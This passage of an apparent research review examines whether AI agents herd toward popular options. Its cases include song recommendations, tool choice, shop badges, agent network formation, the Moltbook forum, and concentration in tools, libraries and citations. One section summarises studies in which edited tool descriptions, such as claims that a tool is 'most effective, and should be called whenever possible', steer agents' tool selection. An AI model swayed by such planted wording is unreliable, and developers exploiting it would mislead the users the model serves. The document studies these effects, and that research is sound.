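By this measure, popularity counts affected reasoning models less than they affected people. Six of the 13 models also matched their independent preferences better than people did under strong influence. The evidence that weaker models herd more than people is strong, because every measure shows it. Whether the best reasoning models do depends on the measure and on whether the list is sorted.

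The two experiments differed in other ways. The agents read lyrics instead of hearing songs, recommended songs instead of downloading them, had to try exactly four, and saw the shuffled titles in a list instead of a grid. Hashemi and colleagues therefore call the human data a qualitative benchmark, and say that a matched experiment with people is still needed.

There is also no correct answer to which song deserves a recommendation, so following the counts was not necessarily a mistake. Agents can learn little about the lyrics from a title, and every earlier recommendation came from an agent that had read them. The independent world is an imperfect standard too, because a song with good lyrics and a dull title would do badly there. But if the counts had been leading agents to the best lyrics, the eight worlds of each model should have ended up with similar favourites, and often they did not.

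Letting agents read twelve songs instead of four helped only a little. Hashemi and colleagues found that average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but a song's share still differed by 2.0 percentage points between worlds, down from 2.4. Qu and colleagues, whose work Hashemi and colleagues summarise, used questions with right answers and found that wrong answers from peers harmed models more than right ones helped them. This is better evidence that models follow others more than they should, though it concerns stated answers rather than accumulated counts.

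### Popularity claims in tool descriptions

Developers can mention a tool's popularity in its description. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how this affects a model's choice of tool. For each of 258 requests from a standard test of tool calling, they offered the model two copies of the right tool, identical except that one had an edited description. They tested each pair in both orders. The table shows how many times the model correctly used the edited copy for each correct use of the original.

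| Sentence added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted by over 10,000 users | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Trusted by over 10,000,000 users | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| Over 1,000 GitHub stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Over 100,000 GitHub stars | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Most effective, and should be called whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |

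The paper found that a combination of edits could raise a tool's use more than elevenfold, but popularity claims contributed little to that increase. They had a modest effect on GPT-4.1 and none on Qwen. The effect was larger on o4-mini, an older reasoning model from OpenAI, which used the version with a claim of 100,000 users about twice as often as the original.

Increasing the stated number of users a thousandfold hardly changed the tool's advantage with GPT-4.1, whereas the feedback formula with α = 0.5 would have multiplied it by about 32. The other tool had no number to compare with, however, so GPT-4.1 may have treated the sentence as general praise rather than as a count. Qwen ignored the user numbers but responded to vaguer wording. When Faghih and colleagues changed "most effective" to "most effective and widely recommended", its preference for the edited tool rose from 3.2:1 to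 6.1:1.

Newer models also responded to vague claims of popularity. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini pairs of tools and added phrases such as "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" to one tool in each pair. The popularity claim raised that tool's share of choices by 18 percentage points in nano and 16 in mini. Calling the tool "world-class" raised its share by 31 points in nano and 39 in mini. Wang had set aside three other kinds of tool for a final check. Neither phrase by itself had a statistically significant effect on these, but the check could only have detected effects of about 16 to 26 points or more. In an earlier exploratory test, claims of popularity shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices by only 1 point and those of three other models by 11 to 21 points.

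Popularity claims probably matter most when agents can't easily tell which tool is better. Wang tested this with all four kinds of praise at once, including popularity. Neither model ever chose a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language for the request. When the praised tool instead had a number that was too low, such as its file-size limit, nano chose it in 51% of trials, up from 16% without praise.

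The effect of list position followed a similar pattern. When the tools had identical descriptions, the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's, but for nano the gap disappeared when a coverage limit determined the choice. This may explain why position had so little effect on most of Hashemi and colleagues' agents, which could tell the songs apart by their 48 different titles.

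### Reviews and badges in a shop

Review counts in online shops are a closer parallel to install counts, because every product on the page has one and an agent can compare them. Allouah and colleagues built a mock shop and randomly varied the price, star rating, number of reviews, position and badges of eight real products. They estimated how much each affected the choices of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

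All three AI models preferred products with more reviews. In the statistical model, the odds of a purchase rise with the number of reviews raised to a power, which is the same form as the feedback formula. This power therefore estimates α if reviews accumulate in proportion to purchases. It was 0.42 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Gemini.

These exponents are all below 1, so review counts alone would not make an early lead gained by chance permanent. They are also not clearly higher than the human exponents, which the Kickstarter experiment and van de Rijt's test with false counts suggest are roughly 0.2 to 0.5, though the tasks were very different. Giving some weight to review counts is also reasonable, since a rating based on a thousand reviews is more reliable than one based on ten. The agents responded more strongly to the ratings themselves. In all three models, an extra 0.1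 stars affected choices about as much as tripling the number of reviews.

Badges could change this. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. If a shop always gives the badge to the product with the most sales, popularity affects the choice both directly and through the badge. The following table uses the experiment's estimates to calculate the long-run split between two products, assuming the same model makes every purchase and nothing else differs.

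| Buyer | α for reviews | One product 10% more attractive, no badge | Equal products, badge for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 54 : 46 | 86 : 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 59 : 41 | 96 : 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 55 : 45 | 98 : 2 |

When the leader gets the badge, whichever of two equal products gets ahead first keeps nearly the whole market. GPT-4.1 would keep a badged product in the lead even if that product were otherwise only half as attractive as its rival. These results are calculated rather than observed, since purchases in Allouah and colleagues' shop did not change the review counts or badges on the next page. They show that a moderate response to review counts can still lead to lock-in when a platform gives a badge to a product with a small lead.

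The agents gave the badge a similar premium when they received the products as a plain text list, the format most agents would get from a catalogue. The premium fell when the prompt told them to put price first. Allouah and colleagues did not include a human group for comparison.

### The same model can respond differently

How strongly agents respond to popularity also depends on the setting. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) put 558 agents, all running the small model Qwen-8B, on a simulated version of the Chinese social network Weibo. Each agent saw between about 7 and 33 posts at a time and could read, like, repost or quote them. The posts showed running totals of likes and reposts, which came from the agents' own actions.

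Agents were far more likely to react to posts that already had many reactions. Peng and colleagues did not set the totals at random, so some of this reflects better posts attracting more reactions. The changes between conditions are more informative. When agents had no information about what other users usually did, the link between popularity and reactions was somewhat weaker with the most posts than with the fewest (a coefficient of 3.8 against 4.6). When the prompt described reposting as the normal behaviour, the link became much stronger as the number of posts grew, from 5.1 to 8.0. A sentence in a system prompt could therefore change how strongly an agent favours popular options, by an amount that depends on how many options it sees.

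### Install counts remain untested

None of these experiments offered agents several rival tools and varied their install counts. Hashemi and colleagues used competing counts for songs, and Allouah and colleagues used them for consumer products. Faghih and colleagues and Wang tested tools, but only one tool in each pair had a popularity claim. Li and colleagues tested newer models, but their tools had no usage figures. It is reasonable to infer that agents would follow install counts, but the effect could range from none, as with Qwen and user numbers, to near-total copying, as with Gemma 3 4B.

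A proper test would need unfamiliar tools, just as Hashemi and colleagues needed new songs. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that 22 models tended to choose better-known answers to multiple-choice questions, even when a less familiar answer was correct and no popularity count was shown. An agent that picks a famous package with a million downloads might be responding to the name. If so, hiding or changing the download count would have no effect. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing the tools, assigning the counts at random and making some of the tools with high counts slightly worse than their rivals.

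The human baseline would also be different for software. Shen and Sood detected no response among developers to small numbers of added stars or downloads. If developers do ignore such additions, even a coding agent that responds to them fairly mildly would follow popularity more than the developers it replaces.

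## What happens when agents choose their own collaborators

An agent choosing a partner may see who already works with whom, and each link it makes changes what the next agent sees. Language models that build a network this way favour well-connected partners when they know little else about them. When partners also differ in skill or role, the agents at the centre are only sometimes the most capable, which affects the accuracy of the whole network.

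### Choosing by links alone

In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Papachristou and Yuan grew networks of 200 nodes by adding one node at a time. Each node was a separate conversation with a language model, which had to pick one existing node to befriend. The prompt listed each existing node and its neighbours, and the model returned a name and a reason. The nodes had no interests or skills, so little except their links set them apart.

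If nodes were chosen at random, the best-connected 10% would get 10% of new links. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all chose well-connected nodes more often than that. GPT-3.5 had the weakest tendency to do this. The tendency became stronger at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and it persisted when the prompt placed the nodes in a school, a workplace or a community.

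If 199 newcomers each make one link at random, the first node gets about 6 links on average. If they choose in proportion to existing links (α = 1), it gets about 16. If they all pick the most connected node, that node gets all 199. At its most random setting, GPT-3.5 produced networks much like the proportional ones. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most connected node so often that their networks looked like stars.

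When Papachristou and Yuan showed the models only each node's number of links instead of its list of neighbours, all the models produced star-like networks. A registry that shows agents little more than a count may lead to similar concentration. But the nodes with the most links were also the oldest, so a model that favoured the first names in a list sorted by arrival would have built much the same network.

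Papachristou and Yuan also fitted a power law to each network and interpreted a larger exponent in newer models as a sign of stronger hubs. A larger exponent normally means fewer large hubs, so the models' choices and the star shapes are better evidence of hubs.

### When candidates have profiles

Popularity mattered less when the models knew more about the candidates. Papachristou and Yuan took real networks and removed one contact from each person they sampled. They then offered a model that contact along with people the person had no link to, 5 or 15 candidates in all, and showed it each candidate's traits and links. They estimated what drove the choices with this formula:

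$$P(j) \propto d_j^{\theta_{PA}}\, w_{ij}^{\theta_H}\, c_{ij}^{\theta_{TC}}.$$

Here $d_j$ is candidate $j$'s number of links, $w_{ij}$ is the number of traits that $i$ and $j$ share, and $c_{ij}$ is their number of common neighbours. The exponent $\theta_{PA}$ plays the same role as the feedback exponent α, but the researchers rescaled the variables first, so the values of the two exponents are only roughly comparable. The table gives the range across five models.

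| Network | Number of links | Shared traits | Common neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friends at three US universities | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.47 to 2.57 | −0.06 to 0.84 |
| Phone calls in Andorra | 0.21 to 0.54 | 0.21 to 3.92 | −0.24 to −0.04 |
| Calls and texts within a company | 0.42 to 1.38 | −2.44 to −0.36 | −0.02 to 1.13 |

In the Facebook and phone networks, shared traits counted for more than the number of links in nearly every test. The exponents for links were well below 1, too low for an early lead to become permanent. In the company network, each person was either a manager or a subordinate, and the models preferred partners of the other rank. Subordinates often linked to managers, which Papachristou and Yuan compare to people seeking to advance their careers. Three of the five models had an exponent for links slightly or clearly above 1 in this network. The same model can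 therefore have an exponent above or below 1, depending on the setting.

Papachristou and Yuan conclude that the models form networks by broadly the same principles as people, but the models' individual choices match people's less closely. In the Facebook networks, GPT-4 chose among 15 candidates and picked the friend that the researchers had removed roughly 12 to 21% of the time, about two to three times the rate expected by chance.

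### Agents that need each other's evidence

These agents had no work to do together. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave agents a reason to choose their collaborators well. Each question came with five snippets of text, and each agent had only one. In one example, the agents had to name a place that a trader praised as the home of the northern fur trade. Only one snippet contained the name, so agents with the other four needed help. A debate version used open questions, such as whether language apps can make someone fluent.

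Every population contained two types of agent, R and B, which differed in their underlying model, in the role their prompt gave them, or in both. A network began with two agents of each type and no links, then grew for 100 steps. At each step, the software that ran the experiment chose one of three events at random:

- A new agent joined and approached existing agents (25% of steps).
- A new agent joined and existing agents approached it (25%).
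- Existing agents approached one another (50%).

Each event consisted of three approaches. Since half the steps added an agent, a run ended with about 54 agents on average.

To approach a target, the source agent wrote a paragraph to persuade it to collaborate. The target read this pitch and the source's snippet, then accepted or refused. If it accepted, it set the connection's weight in three parts: the number of tokens to exchange, the number of extra rounds of conversation and the amount of reasoning effort. The software then rescaled the weights so that every step added one unit of each part, which meant the agents' decisions affected how communication was divided but not the total amount.

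Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured a type's influence by dividing the communication it sent by the communication it received. A type is central in this sense if others listen to it more than it listens to them. If R agents send 60% of all communication and receive 50%, R's influence is 1.2 and B's is 0.8.

### The equation for the two types

Zhang and Krishnamurthy followed each type's share of communication instead of tracking every agent. Let $\theta_t$ be R's share after $t$ steps and $\Delta_{t+1}$ its share of the communication that the next step adds. Then

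$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\Delta_{t+1} - \theta_t}{t+1}.$$

The share rises when R gets more of the new communication than it has of the old, and each step matters less than the one before, as in the urn. (The full version tracks sent and received communication separately, for each of the three parts.) If $F(\theta)$ is the share of new communication that R can expect when its current share is $\theta$, the average path follows

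$$\frac{d\theta}{ds} = F(\theta) - \theta,$$

where $s$ is a rescaled measure of time that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The network is in equilibrium when $F(\theta) = \theta$. Under three assumptions, Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that the shares converge to such a point with probability 1.

The shape of $F$ depends on how much weight each type gives the other. The researchers estimated these weights by training a small model on the agents' decisions, and used the equation to predict how new networks would grow. Over 100 steps, the predicted shares differed from the real ones by about 10% on average for GPT-4.1 paired with GPT-4.1 mini, and by about 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

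### Which agents became central

The stronger model usually became more influential when the agent types differed only in their model. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this the capability-aligned case. But a role assigned in the prompt could reverse the result.

| Difference between the types | Pairs | Usually more influential |
|---|---|---|
| Model size or version | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite; Llama 3.3 70B and 3.1 8B | the stronger model |
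| Model family | GPT and Llama; Gemini and Qwen; Grok and Mistral | the proprietary model (named first) |
| Role, with the same model | Explainer and Verifier; Comprehensive and Selective Analyst; Proponent and Opponent | the role named first |
| Role, with a stronger model for the role named second | the same three pairs of roles | the role named first, despite its weaker model |

The results for roles that used the same model held for both Gemini and GPT agents. Zhang and Krishnamurthy borrow the sociological term "glass ceiling" for cases where equally or more capable agents stay at the edge of the network.

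The agents may have recognised the stronger models by name. The prompts listed the model and role of both agents and included an instruction for the target to base its decision "solely on the agent you judge to be more reliable". An agent that knows GPT-4.1 is better than GPT-4.1 mini could follow this instruction without learning anything from the pitch. That would be a fixed preference based on reputation, which might not help a capable agent with an unfamiliar name. Hiding the model names would show how much they mattered.

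Model names can't explain the results for roles, because they would have pushed choices the other way. A more likely explanation is that an agent told to explain or argue for a position writes a more persuasive pitch than one told to check or oppose. Choosing the more persuasive agent isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent that lacks evidence may reasonably prefer a collaborator whose job is to provide it. The choice does harm if the persuasive agent is also less reliable.

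### How errors spread from the centre

To test this, Zhang and Krishnamurthy let networks form, fixed the links and ran five rounds of communication. In each round, every agent received information from all the agents with links to it, in amounts that depended on the weights. The researchers counted how many agents gave a correct answer and how many repeated a false claim, and averaged the results over 50 questions.

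Correct answers became more common and false claims rarer from round to round when the central agents were the reliable ones, and the reverse happened when they were less reliable. False claims that began with central agents reached more of the network, while those that began at the edge often stayed there. Correct evidence also spread better from the centre.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then weakened the favoured type's advantage. Whenever communication ran from that type to the other, they reduced each part of its weight $w$ by a fixed amount β:

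$$w_\beta = \max(0,\, w - \beta).$$

As β increased, the share of correct answers rose modestly when less reliable agents were at the centre and gradually fell when reliable agents were. Answer quality in the debates changed in the same way. Concentration is therefore harmful or useful depending on which agents are at the centre, so an operator who wants to reduce it first has to find out which agents are reliable.

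Every agent in these tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so any difference in reliability came from the agents' roles or information. The tests therefore don't show that a weaker model at the centre makes a network less accurate. Zhang and Krishnamurthy also recommend strengthening the advantage when it favours capable agents, but they did not test this because β could only weaken it.

### How much of the feedback was built in

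The experiment's title refers to preferential attachment, but the agents did not create all of the feedback. The software decided who would meet whom, and it favoured types that already had more communication. The chance that it drew a candidate from type R was

$$\pi_R = \frac{D_R + \delta N_R}{D + \delta N},$$

where $D_R$ is R's communication so far, $N_R$ is its number of agents, and $D$ and $N$ are the totals for both types. It used communication received when it drew targets and communication sent when it drew sources. The constant δ, set to 1.5, gave every agent some chance of being drawn.

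After $t$ steps, $D$ is $3t$ and $\delta N$ is about $0.75t$, so about 80% of the weight in this draw goes to past communication and 20% to the number of agents. If R has 70% of past communication and half the agents, the software draws R about 66% of the time. Zhang and Krishnamurthy defend this as a model of limited visibility, because real agents can't look at everyone. That is reasonable for a registry that ranks by usage, but the researchers chose how strong to make this part of the feedback.

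A simple calculation shows that if the agents treated both types alike, the software by itself would slowly shrink either type's lead. In a quarter of steps, the source is a newcomer whose type is random. The other sources come from the draw, so a type that has sent 60% of past communication sends about 56% of the new communication. A lucky lead at step 10 would shrink by about 60% by step 100. But the software can magnify a real preference. If the agents' preference alone would give R 54% of the communication sent, the feedback raises R's long-run share to about 60%.

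The theorem assumes that the equation has a single stable equilibrium, so the shares of the two types end up in the same place whatever happens early on. It therefore can't show whether early luck has lasting effects. A market that could lock in to either type would need at least two stable equilibria.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy give a condition that would guarantee a single equilibrium. With their settings, it requires

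$$\rho = \frac{2d\bar{\mu}}{d + \nu\delta} < 1,$$

where $d = 3$ is the number of parts in a weight, $\nu = 0.5$ is the chance that a step adds an agent, and $\bar{\mu}$ is an upper limit on the average weight between any two types. Because each step adds exactly one unit of each part, $\bar{\mu}$ must be at least 1, which makes ρ at least 1.6. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the condition. There may still be only one equilibrium, as there is when agents treat both types alike, but the proof doesn't establish this for the agents in the experiment.

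The design mostly leaves out preferential attachment among individual agents. Once the software had chosen a type, it picked an agent of that type at random, so an agent with twenty links was no more likely to be picked than one of the same type with two. The prompts didn't show link counts either.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy point out that a few agents ended up with many more links than they would in an Erdős–Rényi graph, where every pair has the same chance of a link. A better baseline would be a growing network where everyone chooses at random, because older agents collect more links there too.

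Repeating the experiment with random draws would separate the two sources of feedback. If Explainers were just as influential without the usage-based draw, the agents' preferences would account for the whole effect. To test whether the agents also follow popularity, the researchers would have to show them randomly varied link counts.

### Moltbook, a network of deployed agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026, is the best-studied network of agents outside the laboratory. Agents post, comment and vote there, and its feeds rank posts by score, so votes can bring a post more attention. But an agent's choice of whom to answer has few consequences, so Moltbook is a loose comparison for agents that rely on each other's work.

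Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) analysed its first twelve days in *Let There Be Claws*. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger sample over 40 days for *Form Without Function*.

| | Price and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 28 January to 8 February | 27 January to 9 March |
| Posts | 20,040 | 1,312,238 |
| Share of upvotes for the top 1% of agents | 97.0% | 43.5% |
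| Upvotes for the most popular post | 886,840 | 7,858 |

The 97% share could reflect manipulated votes more than agents' choices. In the first dataset, one post had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts posted or commented. The second dataset covers the same days, but every post in it has less than a hundredth as many votes. The forum may have removed inflated votes before the second dataset was collected, or that dataset may have missed the posts that had them.

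Other kinds of attention were less concentrated. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement over 30 days. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), the top 10% received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

Agents that started posting earlier received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided the agents into quarters by the time of their first post. Agents in the earliest quarter received an average of 1,692 upvotes each (median 21), while those in the latest quarter received 1.9 (median 1). Cumulative advantage would produce this gap, but Price and colleagues list other explanations. Early agents had more time to collect votes and fewer rivals, and they may have had more skilled owners or help from the forum.

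Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which early upvotes move a post up the feed, where it attracts comments and then more upvotes. Posts with more comments did tend to have more upvotes (a correlation of 0.32), while a post's length had almost no relation to its upvotes (0.06). But better posts could also attract more of both, and nobody varied the votes at random to rule this out. The agents with the most karma, a running score based on votes, don't fit the loop well. The top five held a combined 551,000 points but averaged only ten posts each, and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that this karma did not come from taking part.

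Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that the most influential agents changed from day to day, which suggests that popularity did not strongly reinforce itself. The researchers built a separate network of comments and replies for each day. A few agents dominated at first, but their share of influence dropped sharply within days and stayed low. When the researchers posted questions about who was influential, the agents' answers did not converge on anyone.

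This is evidence against lasting hubs, but not necessarily against feedback, because most agents soon left, and an agent that stops posting can't keep a lead. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had gone silent more than two days before the data ended. How agents found one another may also have weakened the feedback. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that 85.9% of first contacts between agents began with a new post in the feed, and the rest through routes such as mentions, direct messages and trending content.

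### How far people steered the agents

People partly shaped the choices that agents made on Moltbook. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a person writes the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for engaging with others, and some owners give their agents more freedom than others do.

Li tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. The software behind most agents woke them at regular intervals, so Li took regular posting as a sign that an agent was acting on its own and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly, and the rest fell in between. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of those who posted in the first six hours after the restart, which is consistent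 with people actively running them.

However, scripts can also produce irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their data and found that 99 had irregular timing. Many acted in bursts with less than a second between actions, too fast for a person. Li's figure of 54.8% may therefore overstate how many agents people were prompting by hand. Even so, few agents clearly acted by themselves.

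A small number of people could also control a large part of the network. Li reports that the security company Wiz traced 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 human accounts. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data, but their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the forum intervened. Zerhoudi and colleagues later found 106,916 owner accounts on the social network X, nearly all linked to just one agent each. But 71% of those accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, so one person could have held many.

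The forum's operators also had a large influence. Agents downloaded a checklist from the site (every 30 minutes from early February) and carried out its steps. When the operators limited what new agents could do on their first day, the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

The checklist and its companion files also influenced where agents posted. Agents could choose among 5,400 communities, but 63% of all posts were in one, m/general. Nearly two thirds of those posts were automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the concentration partly to this spam and partly to the forum's instructions, whose code examples named only m/general.

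## How concentrated agent tools and sources are, and whether choices feed back

Some of the tools and sources available to AI agents are far more popular than others, though the size of the gap depends on whether popularity is measured by stars, downloads or citations. There is much less evidence that agents' own choices have widened these gaps than that the gaps exist.

### MCP servers

Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *MCP in Practice*, counted the GitHub stars of 2,874 MCP servers from the Pulse MCP catalogue. The ten servers with the most stars held 45.7% of the total, and the top 10% held 88.3%. They take this as a sign that many agents rely on a small set of services. But people can star a project without using it, so the figures measure interest more directly than reliance.

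Downloads are a closer measure of use. AISI found download records for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in its survey, covering November 2024 to February 2026. Official servers, which companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google publish, had 45 million of the 78 million downloads, although they contained less than 5% of all the tools in the survey. Servers for software development and other IT work had 90% of downloads. Many of the companies were well known before MCP existed, and they may maintain their servers better than hobbyists, so their lead may not have come from early popularity among agents.

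Download records miss servers that run remotely, including the ready-made connectors in chatbots, so they are most informative about developers who install servers on their own machines. On Smithery, which also counts uses of remote servers, IT tools made up 80% of uses.

### Agent frameworks

An agent framework is a software package with ready-made code for building agents, such as code for calling tools. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 51 Python frameworks using figures collected in April 2026. It reports that the top five had over 93% of the frameworks' monthly downloads from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, though the individual figures it lists give about 92%. LangChain alone had half. By the Herfindahl index, downloads were as concentrated as if they had been split equally among about three frameworks.

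Stars were much less concentrated. The five frameworks with the most stars had 45% of them, and LangChain was the only framework in both top fives.

| Framework | GitHub stars | Monthly downloads | Downloads per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 135,200 | 233.1 million | 1,700 |
| Anthropic SDK | 3,300 | 103.8 million | 31,000 |
| OpenAI Agents | 25,300 | 24.2 million | 960 |
| AutoGen | 57,500 | 1.4 million | 24 |
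| MetaGPT | 67,500 | 42,000 | 0.6 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers often copy MetaGPT's code for experiments but rarely install it as a package. Developers seldom star the Anthropic SDK, but other packages depend on it and download it automatically. Stars build up over a project's life, so a former leader can keep a high count long after users have left. AutoGen probably collected many of its stars before a rival version split off and took some of its users.

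Download counts can also misrepresent how many people choose a framework. Automated systems that rebuild and test software after every change can download the same packages each time, so one busy team may add more downloads than a hundred occasional users. Some frameworks install parts of others, so choosing one can raise another's count.

### Software libraries

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, February 2026) reports the results of 2,430 requests to Anthropic's coding agent. The requests were open-ended, such as "how do i deploy this?", and none named a tool. The agent worked in four new projects, which the researchers restored to their original state after each request.

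In some categories, Claude Code almost always picked the same tool. GitHub Actions got 94% of the picks for automated testing and deployment, and Stripe got 91% for payments. The three Claude models in the survey shared a top pick in 18 of 20 categories when they worked in the same programming language.

However, the favourites were often not the established leaders. Redux, long a leading package for keeping track of an application's data, was never the first choice, while its newer rival Zustand got 65% of picks. For testing, the newer Vitest got 59% and the older Jest 4%. In 12% of all picks, the agent wrote its own code instead of using an outside tool. If many developers accept these choices, some popular tools could become less popular and new favourites could emerge.

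*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* found the opposite tendency. All the models it tested heavily favoured well-established libraries over fast-growing alternatives. They also overused NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, and their use of it differed from the reference solutions in up to 45% of tasks. The study tested older models, mostly on self-contained tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Ong and Vikati could not tell whether Claude Code's favourites were better tools or just more common in its training data.

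Agents that work on real projects seem to use a wider range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of code changes that five coding agents had proposed to projects on GitHub. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, but a few libraries were still very common. Among changes that imported any outside library, 42% of those in Python imported the testing package pytest, and 36% of those in TypeScript and JavaScript imported React, a package for building user interfaces. Many of these libraries were probably in the projects already, so the agents may have been following choices people made years earlier.

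### Scientific papers

Language models tend to cite papers that are already highly cited. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models' reference lists strongly favoured such papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the median real paper each model named had between 359 and 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields. But people also favour well-known papers, so this comparison exaggerates how unusual the models are.

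Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Citing Less Critically*. They took 1,746 conference papers on language processing, removed each sentence that contained citations and asked six models to write a replacement with the same number of real references. Each model saw the paper's title and the sentences before and after the gap. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the original citations.

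For the same type of citation, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers human authors chose. The bias was stronger for citations that criticise or contrast with earlier work, where people more often cite recent and lesser-known papers. The models also preferred older papers, whereas Algaba and colleagues found a preference for newer ones.

Liu and colleagues left out references that they could not match to a database, which were 18% to 60% of the total, depending on the model. Many of these were probably invented. If models are more likely to get the details of obscure papers wrong, leaving these references out would make the models' choices look more popular than they really were. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had the fewest unmatched references and the strongest popularity bias, so the omissions are unlikely to be the main explanation for the bias.

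The models in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* gave the top tenth of papers 23% to 30% of their citations even when citation counts were hidden, compared with 15.6% if they had chosen at random. Eight experts who chose from some of the same lists showed no comparable shared preference, though one of them made most of the choices. The models might have learned during training what a highly cited paper usually looks like, or they might share a judgement about quality unrelated to past citations.

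### Websites in AI search

AI search engines cite a wide range of websites. *Synthetic Sources?*, a May 2026 audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, found that the 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of citations, and that the engines cited 59% of the 7,675 domains only once. Wikipedia, the most-cited domain, received under 4%.

Concentration can be much higher within one service or one kind of source. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) analysed 160,860 citations and found that one domain received 28.6% of those in the app for Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. The study links this to the ecosystem of Douyin, ByteDance's video platform, so the concentration looks more like a default set by the owner than a result of popularity. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found that most citations of news sites went to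 a small number of outlets, but models from different companies cited different outlets.

Ordinary search may favour popular sites more than AI search does. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results were among the million most popular, compared with 81% to 86% for five AI search systems. But one of the five, a version of GPT with search as a tool, cited sites that typically ranked higher in popularity than Google's. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) also found that Google's ordinary search was more likely than its AI products to retrieve popular sites, while the AI products were more likely to retrieve content that Google owns. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), only about a quarter of the 100 domains that GPT's search cited most were also in Google's top 100.

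The move to AI search therefore changes which sites get attention and may take some of it away from the current leaders. The bias towards highly cited papers doesn't seem to carry over to websites in general, possibly because an AI search engine starts from pages that match the question, while a model that suggests references without searching relies on what it learned in training.

### Do agents' choices raise the counts?

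Installing a tool can raise the download count that later agents see. In AISI's example, a developer who adds an MCP server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine adds a download to the public record. An agent that sets up its own environment would do the same. But the registries' figures don't separate agents' installations from people's, so nobody knows how much agents add to the counts.

Coding agents seem to add few new packages to established projects. In Twist and Zhang's data, only 1.3% of proposed changes added one. The agents spread their choices widely, with 1,119 different packages among 2,128 additions. But Twist and Zhang studied only projects with more than 100 stars, and a single change that starts a new project can add many packages at once. Agents probably have more influence in new projects, where nobody has chosen the packages yet.

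A few coding agents could account for much of this influence. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that adoption of coding agents on GitHub had grown rapidly since March 2025 and that a few agents made up most of it. If one agent sets up a large share of new projects, its fixed preferences could change the public counts even if it doesn't respond to popularity.

Some choices are not recorded in any count. For example, when Claude Code writes its own login system, no package gains a download. Such choices may become more common as building software gets cheaper. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) discusses a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents.

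Agents' choices may take years to affect long-run counts of software reuse. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) found 332,693 commits (saved sets of code changes) by AI agents in a very large archive of public code. But only 58 of 18,247 scientific software projects showed signs of using coding agents, and most of the counted reuse of scientific software happened in the decade before these agents arrived. Agents therefore contributed little to the present leaders' position in this field.

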